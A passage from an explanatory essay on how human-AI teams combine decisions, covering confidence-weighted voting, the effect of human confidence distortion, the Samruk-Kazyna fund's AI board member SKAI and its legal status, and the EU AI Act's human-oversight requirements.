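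This result depended on the confidence ratings. When the researchers set every rating to the same value, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's announcement of the paper's publication in *Patterns* in 2025, also stresses the importance of confidence.

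In the researchers' other test, 145 people and five image classifiers identified objects in distorted pictures. Adding a human still helped, but ignoring confidence did no harm. The rule that ignored confidence could still give more weight to members with better records, which seems to have been enough for that task.

Two features of the neuroscience test limit what it implies for a team like Dana's. The experts answered alone, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards, so nobody lost a vote or had a reason to change their confidence. The researchers also avoided the strongest models at the time, because a vastly better teammate leaves a human little to add. Today's models are far more capable than Llama 2, so the benefit of adding a human may have shrunk or disappeared on this task.

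### When any combination can help

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied the limits of all rules that combine a person's and an AI's answers using how confident each is. They cite an analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations beat the better of the human or the AI alone in only 30% of cases.

One of their results explains why a two-member team can't just vote. If Dana and Alpha settle disagreements with a coin toss, the team's accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies, however independent their errors are. If Dana is right 80% of the time and Alpha 70%, the team is right 75% of the time, and Dana would do better alone. To beat its better member, the team needs some sign of who is right when they disagree, and confidence can provide it.

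Confidence is only useful if the two members' errors are different enough. In Guo and colleagues' model, no confidence-based rule can beat the better member once the correlation between their errors passes a threshold. If Dana and Alpha go wrong on the same cases, the cases they still disagree on tend to be ones where both are nearly guessing, so neither's confidence helps settle them. The formula for the threshold is accurate only for members who do little better than chance, so a team of experts can't use it to work out exactly how much correlation is too much.

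The researchers checked the idea on 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2% over their better member, while the gain for pairs above it was 0.3% and not statistically significant. Among pairs below the threshold, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighting answers by confidence | 82.3% |
| Majority voting | 79.1% |
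| Always following the AI | 78.4% |

The theory predicts a gain for these pairs, so the advantage of using confidence would be smaller across all pairs. The images appear to be from the same collection that Yáñez and colleagues used, but confidence made no difference in their study. The results most likely differ because the 3.2-point advantage here is measured against majority voting, which ignores who in the pair has the better record. Some of that advantage may therefore come from weighting people by accuracy, not from their confidence in each answer.

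### What distorted confidence does to the rule

All these rules assume that a given level of confidence indicates the same accuracy as it did when the weights were set. This may not hold because, as earlier sections described, people's confidence can drift towards an AI's, fall after failures that were not their fault, and possibly rise after weak AIs outvote them.

Suppose Dana is right 90% of the time on half the cases and guesses on the other half. Alpha and Beta are independent, and each has a 70% chance of being right on every case and states 70% confidence. The team weights each answer by the log-odds of its stated confidence.

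| Dana's state | Stated confidence on strong cases | Stated confidence on guesses | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90% | 50% | 80.0% |
| Discouraged | 80% | 50% | 78.4% |
| Overconfident when guessing | 90% | 85% | 70.0% |

When the human is well calibrated, her vote has enough weight to beat both AIs on her strong cases and no weight when she is guessing. If a discouraging run of results leads her to report 80% confidence when she should report 90%, the AIs can outvote her on the cases she knows best, and the team does no better than with equal votes. If she is overconfident when guessing, she overrules both AIs with answers that are no better than chance, and the team loses 10 points.

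A rule like Yáñez and colleagues' can correct some distortions. If Dana's ratings were always twice as high as they should be, the regression would halve her weight. But it can't recover information her ratings no longer contain, for example if she rates herself almost equally sure of everything. It is also slow to adjust to sudden changes. If losing votes to the AIs lowers her ratings this month, weights based on last month's cases will give her too little influence. She will then lose more votes, which may lower her ratings further.

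Guo and colleagues give a formula for how badly poor confidence ratings narrow the range in which teams can gain:

new threshold = old threshold × (1 − 2ε)

Here ε measures how far a person falls short of having 100% confidence whenever they are right and 0% whenever they are wrong, a much stricter standard than calibration. The well-calibrated Dana in the table averages 76% when right and 57% when wrong, a gap of only 19 points, so her ε is 0.81. The formula would then give a threshold below zero and rule out any gain with an independent partner. But she and Alpha alone would be right 80% of the time if she decided her strong cases and Alpha decided the rest. The formula correctly shows that worse ratings leave less room for a team to gain, but its numbers are not a usable guide for real people.

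A team that wants to weight answers by confidence should therefore collect Dana's confidence rating before she sees any AI's answer, and recalculate the weights regularly. It should also not reward her for winning votes, because that would give her a reason to inflate her ratings.

### Does a powerful AI stop people improving?

Dana is a student and could get better, so accuracy today is not the only consideration. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* reports an experiment on an AI teammate's influence over resources that the whole team shares. AIs whose influence increased over time could stall people's improvement, while those whose influence decreased could encourage people to perform better. Highly influential AIs also made people feel a greater mental workload.

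An AI's vote could plausibly have an effect similar to that of control over shared resources, though the two are different. When AIs win most decisions, Dana gets fewer chances to try her own proposals and has less reason to work on them. If votes do have this effect, a team could give the AIs' votes a lot of weight at first and reduce it as she improves. The team would build some worse bridges in the meantime. That is acceptable in a classroom, but worse decisions may not be acceptable in a hospital.

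People's acceptance of the AI is a poor way to monitor its effect on their performance. In the experiment, acceptance depended less on that effect than on whether the AI used its influence to serve their personal goals. Dana could like an AI that helps her get what she wants even if her own skills don't improve.

### SKAI, an AI on a board

The best-documented real case of an AI vote is at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which holds $96 billion in assets. An AI system called SKAI joined its board on 26 September 2025, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. A week later, the fund announced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund says that SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, analyses the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008, and is meant to make decisions better informed and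 more transparent.

SKAI first took part in a meeting that October. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI's contribution was to report that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and would exceed the annual plan. Any adviser could have supplied these figures. Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items", but the government's account gives no breakdown of the votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether SKAI ever disagreed with the other directors or, if it did, whether it was right to.

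SKAI has much less power than Alpha and Beta have on Dana's team. The board decides by simple majority. A 2026 draft filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange, from a railway company the fund owns, lists seven members including SKAI. On a board of seven, SKAI's vote can settle a decision only if the other six split three to three. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) had given the number as eight in May. With eight, SKAI could turn a four-to-three majority into a tie.

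These calculations assume that SKAI's vote counts the same as anyone else's. The news agency Fergana reported that it does, but asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. But in its description of the board, the Hong Kong filing *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* calls SKAI an "additional member on a pilot basis" and does not specify its voting power.

The vote also has a legal problem. Birchall writes that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's analysis, Ospanov (2025) says the likely difficulty is that the law on joint stock companies requires a director to be a natural person, meaning a human. The fund has replied that a separate law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board, but Ospanov points out that this doesn't settle who is eligible to be a director.

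Even if the appointment is valid, a person must load SKAI's documents and sign its ballot when the board votes by correspondence, as it did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. The law forbids directors to delegate their functions. If a court decided that relying on a person for these tasks was delegation, or that SKAI could not count towards a quorum, it might overturn decisions worth billions. Ospanov advises investors to seek written assurances that the fund will compensate them if this happens.

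The pilot's future is uncertain. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that investigators detained the fund's chief executive in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The government appointed a successor on 1 December. According to Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, the president criticised ineffective boards at a meeting that day and ordered reform proposals within a month.

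### Does the AI need a vote?

Supporters of AI in the boardroom argue that it can absorb years of data and challenge a director who is ignoring the facts. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a company that administers board meetings, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. Other companies use it to raise objections. One chief executive has an AI play an activist investor, and a director at another company asks an AI to argue against every acquisition.

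Apart from breaking ties, none of this requires a vote. A good objection can persuade people even if the objector can't vote. An investment company in Abu Dhabi has given an AI a place on its board as a non-voting observer. Pippa Begg has a commercial interest in AI having a larger role, because her company sells AI software to boards. She expects AI to interrupt meetings and disagree with directors, but she still calls a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

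Giving an AI a vote adds something to advice only when people hear a good objection and reject it anyway, as confident quizbowl experts did in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Two AIs with votes could have overruled those experts whenever the AIs agreed with each other. But those teams, in which people had the final say, were far more accurate than a typical AI alone. Binding the teams to the AIs' majority would have prevented some stubborn mistakes, but it would also have discarded much of the judgement that made the teams accurate.

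Groupthink is a more serious objection than it first appears, because an AI has more power than its official vote suggests when its advice influences how people vote. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, worries that boards will rely on a tool that few members understand and whose answers they can't test. Suppose that directors also use the AI to prepare for meetings, and that one of Dana's two human colleagues always votes as it recommends. An AI with one vote on a board of four would then effectively have two. On a team of three, the same habit would give it a majority.

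Giving an AI a vote can also make it unclear who answers for a bad decision. As McEnteggart says, nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law. If SKAI broke a three-to-three tie and the investment failed, three directors would have opposed it and the other three wouldn't have had enough votes to approve it alone. If the AI only advises, this gap doesn't arise, because a person always makes the decision. But advice can be unfair in a different way, because Arnestad and colleagues found that observers blame people more for an AI's mistake if those people could in theory have stepped in. A veto that Dana can't realistically use would make her responsible without giving her any real power.

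European law puts weight on that power. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in hiring or lending. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine
- disregard, override or reverse the output
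- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

The Act's original timetable applied these duties to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so an organisation should check which dates are in force for its type of system.

Article 14 does not mention AI votes, but a hiring panel on which two AIs could outvote the only human would be hard to reconcile with a power to override. Giving that person a veto, or giving humans most of the votes, would let humans overrule the AIs but would not help them judge when to do so. An overseer who has lost confidence in her own judgement after months of losing votes may not use the override, and one who has never seen the results of her vetoes may use it too often. To guard against both problems, the panel could have her record her own decision before she sees the AIs' decisions, and later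 show her how a representative sample of her disagreements with them turned out.
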